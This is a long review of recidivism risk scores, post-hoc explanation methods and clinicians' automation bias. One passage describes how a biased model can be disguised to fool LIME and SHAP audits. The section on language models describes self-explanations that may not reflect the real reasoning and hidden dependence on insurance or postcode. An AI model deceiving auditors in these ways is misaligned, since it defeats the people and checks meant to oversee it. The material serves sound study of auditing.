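A court can choose which measure to give up, but each choice has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants in Broward County the same false positive rate as White defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% under COMPAS. The court could instead set a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would bring both kinds of error closer together across the races. A flag would then mean a higher risk for a Black defendant than for a White one. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases.

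How much the disparity matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for Black and White defendants then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates and a 12-month gap between the penalties, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average. If a flag led to job training instead, White reoffenders would miss out on help more often than Black reoffenders.

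Publishing the formula would not remove the conflict, because the derivation holds whether the score comes from a secret formula, a public one or a judge's hunch. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a rule anyone can check, which flags every defendant aged 24 or younger and nobody else. In the Broward data, this rule has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, because the Black defendants were younger (median age 27, against 33).

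Disclosure would still help. People can see where this rule's disparity comes from and argue about whether age should count against a defendant, whereas with COMPAS they first have to guess what the formula does.

### What secrecy hid

ProPublica had to guess in a second analysis, a regression that estimated how race relates to the score, controlling for other facts. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than White defendants of the same age group, sex and criminal record who had the same outcome afterwards. This seems to show that the formula penalises defendants for their race or a proxy for it.

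Rudin and colleagues think the real explanation is age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score falls in a straight line as age rises. The researchers tested this by looking at people with no earlier arrests or criminal record. Those people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the documentation were right, they would form a straight lower edge on a graph of scores against age. The edge was curved, and the score appeared to fall steeply among young adults and more slowly later on. When the researchers subtracted this curve from the scores, adding race barely improved their predictions of what was left.

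The Black defendants were generally younger than the White defendants, so a regression that treats age too crudely can attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published tables actually sort people into three age bands, but the objection still applies, because the median Black defendant and the median White defendant both fall into the middle band (25 to 45) and the regression treats them as the same age.

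Their conclusion that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race is harder to accept in full. They had none of the 22 answers about education, work and drug use that go into the scores, and they describe their reconstruction as a conjecture that only the company could verify. They also suggest that the false positive rates prove little, because those rates don't account for age and criminal record. But a wrongful flag harms a person who would not have reoffended, whether it came from race or age. Chouldechova also found that the racial disparity in these rates persists among defendants with few earlier offences.

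I don't expect outsiders to settle this from the available data, which supports the main complaint of Rudin and colleagues. Secrecy can hide a biased formula or make a fair one look biased. Northpointe's description of its own product appears to have been misleading for years, and nobody outside the company could check it.

Secrecy also lets clerical errors go unnoticed. A COMPAS form has 137 entries, so if 1% of entries were wrong, about three-quarters of forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin and colleagues suggest that almost every form would contain several, which overstates the effect of a 1% error rate. In the Broward data, they found people who had more than 20 earlier charges, including armed robbery, but received the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect wrong or missing entries but cannot rule out that the formula itself produces such scores.

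Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He could show that the entry was wrong but not that it had changed his score, because he would have needed the formula. Rudin and colleagues conclude that letting defendants see their inputs is not enough.

They acknowledge that a public formula does not prevent typing errors. By their account, a California court released a defendant after someone entered too short a criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system, and the man then killed a bystander. But an error is much easier to find when the formula is short and public, and its effect on the score is easy to work out.

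### Predictions by untrained people

Secrecy might be justified if the secret formula predicted much better than the alternatives. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested this on the Broward data. They recruited 400 people online, without requiring legal training, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants that gave sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

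Dressel and Farid also fitted a linear model that used only age and the number of earlier convictions. It predicted about as well as COMPAS with its 137 inputs. Other researchers have since fitted short rule lists to the same data with similar results.

A later experiment suggests that risk scores can be useful, although these findings are often taken to mean the opposite. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, noted that the original participants had learned after every prediction whether they were right. Judges rarely learn this. Participants had also seen only a few facts, nearly all of them useful, while a real case file is full of distractions. Nearly half of the defendants described had reoffended, which made the rate easy to guess.

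Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. Under the original conditions, they got nearly the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked about violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested.

| Who predicts | Any crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| People who learn the result each time | 64% | 83% |
| People who do not | 62% | 60% |
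| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

People overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the true rate. COMPAS predicted violence with 89% accuracy, but predicting that nobody would be violent would have been just as accurate. It is fairer to compare how well people and formulas rank defendants by risk. In one set of cases from another state, with fuller descriptions, the half of defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58% of the reoffenders. The figure was 74% for a commercial instrument and 80% for the researchers' own regression.

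So there is a good case for using statistics in these decisions, but not for keeping them secret, because a regression that the researchers fitted themselves did at least as well as the commercial products. The participants were members of the public, so we can't tell from these experiments how well experienced judges would have done.

### What the arrest records leave out

All of these accuracy figures use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics from 2015 in which US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people counted as successes in the Broward data may have committed crimes for which they were never arrested.

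This would matter less if police caught offenders of every group equally often. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 40% and 30%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend equally often, and testing the score against the same records will not reveal the error. The healthcare cost model had the same flaw because it used bills to measure illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could use laboratory results as a better measure, but the problem is harder to fix in the courts because there is no such test for undetected crime. COMPAS also uses earlier arrests to calculate its scores.

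When a judge chose jail or cash bail, the records also don't show what the defendant would have done if released unconditionally. Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem. ProPublica allowed for time in jail in part of its analysis, but this only adjusts for how long people were free. It cannot supply the missing outcomes of people who stayed in jail, and in Broward County the scores influenced who those people were. Although a hospital can test a sepsis model with its scores hidden, a court cannot release everyone to find out which high scores were wrong.

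### What judges do with the scores

A score affects a defendant only if a judge acts on it, and judges often do not. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. A before-and-after comparison like hers can mislead if something else changed in the same years.

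Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe to be the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in a real court. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA is public. It uses age and a short list of facts about the defendant's criminal record, and local rules turn its scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only when the case number was even.

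The early results covered 1,891 defendants. Without the printout, the judge released 705 of 943 on a signature, with no money to pay, compared with 705 of 948 with the printout. The scores may have made decisions milder for women and harsher for men with high scores, but the researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive.

Decisions about individuals could improve even if the total did not change. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, looked for this in a slightly updated version of the same data and found a way around the selective labels problem. Because cases were randomly assigned, both groups contain about the same share of people who would reoffend if released on a signature. The judge either releases such a person, which shows up in the records as a mistake, or demands cash. So if one group has fewer visible mistakes, the judge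 must have demanded cash from more of the people who would have reoffended. The same reasoning works for people who would not have reoffended. This method cannot give the judge's total error rate, but it can give the difference that the scores make to it.

That difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had, but they became no more accurate. Always following the recommendation would have led to substantially more needless demands for cash bail, because the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Decisions by a large language model available at the time would also have been less accurate than the judge's.

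A trial of the same instrument in Utah had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first decision from the file, without a hearing. They released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and about 24% when they had one, a difference far too large to be chance. According to the trial's tables, about 16% of all defendants in the group without scores and 17% in the group with scores were arrested again within two years, a difference small enough to be chance.

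In both trials, seeing the recommendation raised the judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points, but the overall effect on decisions differed. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judge, and the changes towards harsher and more lenient decisions cancelled out. In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the recommendations, which favoured release in about two-thirds of cases, so agreeing with them more often meant more releases. Even so, Utah judges who saw a recommendation to release followed it less than a third of the time.

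This makes it risky to generalise from any one court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to examine how much a trial's estimated effect depends on the judges in it. It replaces the real decisions with those of simulated judges who respond to scores in different ways.

Imai and colleagues also question whether a risk score is the right thing to give a judge. The score estimates what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but not what bail would change. Some defendants would reoffend with or without bail, and others would not reoffend in either case. Bail prevents some defendants from committing a crime, and it may lead others to commit one, for example if they lose a job while in jail. A high score does not identify which defendants bail would stop, so a judge who believes the score still has to guess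 whether bail will do any good. A doctor who believes a sepsis alert at least has a treatment that is known to help.

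## How do post-hoc explanations work, and do they match what the model does?

A hospital or court that relies on a black-box model can run a second program to generate reasons for each output. This is still standard advice. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, suggest making AI in cardiology easier to interpret by using simpler models or by combining several post-hoc tools to decode complex ones.

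The usual tools are LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. Most of them show something true about the model, but usually something narrower than a doctor or judge would assume. Some popular saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a single prediction of any model. It relies on the fact that a complicated curve looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough. The program works as follows:

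1. It breaks the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some pieces removed at random.
3. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It fits a short linear formula to those outputs, and copies that resemble the original case count for more.

The weights in that formula are the explanation. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To find the weights, the program minimises this sum over all the copies, with a limit on how many pieces the formula may use:

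error = Σ (closeness to the original) × (model's output − formula's output)²

The error is a rough measure of fidelity, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing such a measure to the user. They accept that if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear formula may be faithful to it. The choice of pieces can also rule out a good explanation. For example, if a model labels every brownish photograph "retro", a list of important patches won't reveal this, because the colour is in all of them.

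### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and the prediction as the result. It measures how much the prediction changes when an input is revealed, and averages this over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

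Here are two invented sepsis models that use only a patient's age and lactate, a blood measurement.

| What is known about the patient | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate only | 30% | 40% |
| Age only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

In model A, if lactate becomes known first, it adds 20 points and age then adds 30. If age becomes known first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 40. The averages are:

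lactate = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

age = (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points

Together they account for the 50 points between 10% and 60%. For any number of inputs n, the attribution for input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

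Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs that meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

In model B, lactate adds 30 points and age adds 20 in either order, so SHAP gives the same explanation as for model A. But the inputs act separately in model B, while in model A lactate matters twice as much once age is known.

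The difference would matter to a doctor who wanted to know how the prediction would change if the patient's lactate returned to normal. If we treat an unknown lactate as a normal one, model A's prediction drops to 20% and model B's to 30%. Subtracting lactate's 30 points from 60% gives 30%, which is right for model B but wrong for model A. SHAP's calculation is correct, but its two values cannot convey all the information in a table of four numbers.

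The software also has to approximate when explaining real models. The COMPAS form has 137 entries, and the number of possible combinations of them has 42 digits, so SHAP can only try a sample. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people's records, usually as if the inputs were unrelated. This can produce impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of convictions, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores them.

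### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the calculation, which gives crisp pictures.

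A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not how the model uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produced essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Papers that print only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Similarly, if a map highlights part of a lung on an X-ray, a radiologist can't tell from it whether the network responded to disease there or to something about the scanner.

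Counterfactual explanations avoid the question of how the model works. They state a change that would have led to a different output, as in this example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan, but would have got it with £45,000. To find such a change, a program looks for an altered case x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

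λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′.

The distance measure largely determines which explanation people get. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a below-average predicted score, the change proposed under a simple distance measure was to raise the earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Under a measure that allows for how much each input varies between people, the proposed change was to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and keep the grades the same.

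Counterfactuals were useful in the same experiment because they revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. For Black students, the program's suggestions included becoming White.

A counterfactual accurately describes the model's output for an altered case, because the program has run the model on that case, but it may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk, and their program calculated that one woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. They deliberately did not model how insulin, weight and age affect each other, so the counterfactual is not medical advice, but it could help her check whether the clinic recorded her insulin correctly.

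### Would a faithful explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of a black-box model must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation instead and would not need the black box. She concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain black boxes afterwards.

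Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented one of the leading post-hoc methods, write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Lundberg and Lee, who invented another, start from the observation that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

The argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. Rudin points out that if such an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who can run both can find the cases where their outputs differ. Her other example is more worrying because comparing outputs would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. In the data Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so an explanation could match most of the model's predictions with a rule based on race. The defendant would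 then hear that the model relied on race when it did not, which is the mistake she thinks ProPublica made about COMPAS.

But a statement can be incomplete without being wrong. The sentence about the £45,000 income is true, though it describes almost nothing of the loan model and could not replace it. Rudin shows that a short explanation of a complex model must leave things out, but not that what remains is false. Whether it is false depends on the method and on what people conclude from it.

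A partial account can also be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages from the same collection correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Knowing that the program used these words was enough for the developers to see that it would fail elsewhere, even without a complete account, and they could confirm the problem by counting how often the words appeared in each group of messages.

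A developer looking for faults can check a clue this way and drop it if it reveals none, but a defendant asking why their score is high needs an account that is true of their own case, and usually cannot check it. Rudin suggests calling post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. Those names would be more accurate for most of them, though not for counterfactuals.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

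A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways on several networks that recognise photographs, clothing and handwritten digits.

First they replaced the networks' parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even after all the trained parameters had been replaced.

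After the randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative values from Integrated Gradients no longer resembled the original, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible. Someone judging the result only by eye could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

The team then trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without any training. If a saliency map for a CT scan would look the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain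 how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test. It highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, and any method that traces outlines will highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything.

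So the original test does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless, but passing a test on specially made pictures doesn't show that its maps are faithful for chest X-rays. A hospital would have to repeat the tests on its own images. A more direct check is to alter the highlighted part of an image and see whether the prediction changes, as the COVID-19 researchers did with the markers on X-rays.

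### A biased model with innocent explanations

While Adebayo and colleagues looked for explanation methods that fail by accident, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* whether a dishonest developer could make them fail deliberately. Using data on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, they built a model that rated every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, and then disguised it.

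The disguise exploits the altered copies on which LIME and SHAP depend. These copies often look quite unlike real people, so a model can treat them differently. The disguised model discriminated against real defendants and behaved innocently on the invented ones. In the simplest version, LIME named a meaningless decoy as the most important input for all the test cases, although race alone had decided the output. SHAP was harder to fool. Race lost first place in 84% of cases when the team used one decoy and in 67% when it used two. (The introduction to the paper claims that neither method flagged race as important for any test case, which these figures for SHAP contradict.)

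The experiment shows that a court should not accept a clean SHAP report from a vendor as proof that an instrument ignores race, though there is no evidence here that any vendor has used this kind of attack. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to defend against it.

Comparing the model's results by race would have been a simpler check, and it would have exposed the bias. For real defendants in the test data, the version built to fool LIME always gave the same result as the openly biased model, and the version built to fool SHAP did so in 91% of cases. Both versions rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than everyone else. ProPublica needed only public records to compare COMPAS scores in this way. Such a comparison cannot show which input caused a disparity, but it does not depend on how the model treats invented defendants.

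### Methods that disagree

Basile and colleagues recommend using several post-hoc tools together, but this helps only if people know what to do when the tools disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted two methods as disagreeing when they gave different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score.

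The team then measured this for six methods. One test used a neural network trained to predict, from seven facts about a defendant such as age, sex and number of earlier crimes, whether COMPAS had rated that defendant as high or low risk. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants.

How much the methods disagreed depended on the data. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). But for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001. On the two datasets about people, disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for a logistic regression.

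Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they often measure different things. In the three-parameter sepsis formula from earlier, each year of age adds 0.03 to z. A gradient method reports this 0.03 for every patient. SHAP compares the patient with the average, so if the average age is 60, the attribution for age is 0.03 × (age − 60). A 60-year-old gets zero and a 50-year-old gets −0.3, although in the formula risk rises with age for all patients. Both results are correct, but someone who sees only "age: 0" might well conclude that the model ignores age.

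Few users seem to have a good way to choose between methods. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The participants were technical specialists, so doctors and lawyers are unlikely to find the choice easier.

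Developers can reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes controlling it during training, so that the methods agree more on the finished model. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations match what the model does. Two methods can agree because they share an assumption, and even a correct attribution can fit two different models, as the lactate example shows.

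A single method can also give very different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same prediction, as Leonelli (2026) stresses in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*. In court, two defendants with almost the same record and the same score might then receive different reasons for that score.

### What attributions cannot settle

Most people who read an attribution want to know how the model's output would change if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably show this for complex models.

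A SHAP attribution alone does not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a model predicts sepsis from body temperature alone, its average predicted risk is 20%, and both high and low temperatures raise the prediction. It predicts a 30% risk for a patient at 39.5°C and also for a patient at 35.5°C. Because temperature is the only input, SHAP must assign it the whole difference from the average, so both patients get "temperature: +10 points". Yet cooling would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

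The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the inputs act separately in the model, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. The proof relies on such attributions depending on how the model behaves far from the patient as well as nearby. Adjusting a model's outputs for distant cases can therefore produce any attribution without changing how the model behaves near the patient. So for every model whose prediction rises with an input near the patient, there is another whose prediction falls and which gets the same attribution.

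Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in the same terms that doctors use for a diagnostic test. Someone who uses the attribution to decide whether a model has some property can be right about models with the property (sensitivity) and about models without it (specificity). The theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 50% for both, so no rule based on attributions alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

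This result describes the worst case for flexible models such as neural networks, where the counterexamples are possible, and doesn't apply to linear ones. Real training might rarely produce such models, so the team also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. No method did much better than chance on images, but this was a harsh test because it treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas doctors ask about regions.

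The mistake occurs in medical research too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials. The study concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival, but the values alone do not justify that conclusion.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if a group of inputs is correlated, like several blood tests that rise together in an infection. It proposes attributing the output to the whole group instead, and shows that this can avoid the failure.

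Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times with the input changed. For instance, to find out whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can alter the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. This approach is more reliable than any of the attribution methods they tested. It requires permission to run the model, but no access to its parameters. A hospital that has bought a system can usually run it, but a defendant with a COMPAS score has no way to enter a different age and see whether the score changes.

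None of these experiments shows how often explanations are wrong in general. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) concludes from 67 studies of medical imaging that explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. It is better to ignore this figure, because it does not follow from the paper's results. The paper pools correlations between how important a method rated parts of an image and how much the prediction changed when those parts were covered. The pooled values were 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for GradCAM and 0.38 for SHAP, but a correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of explanations are right. Another passage inconsistently puts LIME's fidelity at 30–40%. The reference list has only 38 entries, so readers cannot trace the 55–68% figure back to the 67 studies.

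### Language models that explain themselves

Rystrøm and colleagues warned that the fluent explanations large language models write for their own answers are not guaranteed to reflect how the models reached those answers. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by adding one likely word after another.

If a model gives a diagnosis before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the diagnosis. If it writes out its steps first, they become part of the text it uses to produce the diagnosis, so they can influence it. But the diagnosis may also depend on parts of the case that the steps never mention.

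Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a short commentary without new data, adds that models need written steps for some problems but not others. A model may have to work through the evidence in writing to diagnose a mysterious illness. For an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it could leave out the steps, or write different ones, and still give the same answer, so its explanation of the X-ray is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer.

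The commentary also describes a failure that nobody could detect by reading explanations one at a time. A model might give sensible clinical reasons for every patient while its recommendations varied with patients' insurance or postcode. A hospital can test for this by submitting the same case twice and changing only the insurance. If the recommendation changes and the written reasons don't mention insurance, the reasons are unfaithful. Testers can also delete or alter one of the written steps, and if the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step. Language models often give varying answers to the same question, so testers need to run each version many times. These tests cover only the changes that testers think to try.

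Such tests may become more important. Massachusetts General Hospital warns that future models could do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. It also warns that developers might shorten the written steps to save time, or train models to give reasons that merely sound logical.

Interpretability researchers try to read those internal numbers directly. They look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a symptom, then change a pattern to see whether the answer changes as expected. An account that passes this test describes part of the real calculation, which a written explanation may not. But it covers only the part the researchers have traced, and they need access to the inside of the model, which hospitals and courts normally don't have when they use an outside company's model over the internet.

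Leonelli would rather not rely on the language model's reasons. He thinks Rudin's advice to choose a simpler model came from a time when people still had that choice, and that a decision tree cannot do what a language model does. He proposes using the language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. Experts would draw up the network in advance as a diagram of facts linked by explicit probabilities. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract the claimant's income, employment and residence, and the network would calculate whether the claimant qualifies. The record of that calculation would be the actual reasoning, so the claimant could object to a particular step.

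SHAP values are calculated from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, so Leonelli overstates his case when he writes that LIME and SHAP explanations have no formal relationship to the model. His own design is still a proposal, and he admits that turning ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a letter about a claimant's income, the network will make correct inferences from a false input. But the claimant can compare the recorded income with the letter, which is much easier than checking a language model's reasoning.

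## Do explanations help doctors and courts catch the AI's mistakes?

An explanation that only approximates a model would still be useful if it helped people notice when the model was wrong. US regulators hope explanations will do this. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

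Experiments on explanations measure four different things: whether people trust the system more, whether they understand it better, whether their decisions become more accurate, and whether they reject more of its wrong outputs. Only the rejection of wrong outputs tests the safety claim directly. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy depends on two kinds of behaviour:

accuracy = (share of outputs that are right × how often people follow them) + (share that are wrong × how often people reject them)

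If a model is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy depends far more on following its right outputs than on rejecting its wrong ones. An explanation that simply made people more likely to follow the model would therefore raise accuracy, but it would also make doctors and judges less likely to catch the model's mistakes.

### How readily doctors accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in it and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms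 correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got the unaltered advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

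A trial with pathologists found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI output to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. That percentage is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 readings. The pathologists were led astray in about one in ten of those. This is still far better than the mammogram result, but nobody had set out to win the pathologists' confidence and then mislead them.

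### Heatmaps that gave a biased model away

Explanations should help most when they make a model's error obvious. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) created this situation in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants worked online, reading descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

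The clinicians assessed two patients without help and got 73% of these judgements right. For the next six patients, they saw an AI model's rating of each diagnosis. A randomly chosen 226 of them also saw a heatmap of the X-ray, a kind of saliency map. The other 231 saw only the ratings.

Some of the models were reasonably accurate, while the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. The Hospitalist gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline in each condition:

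| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse than they had without AI. The biased ratings mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice that the model was using irrelevant areas and stop relying on it, but that the heatmaps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

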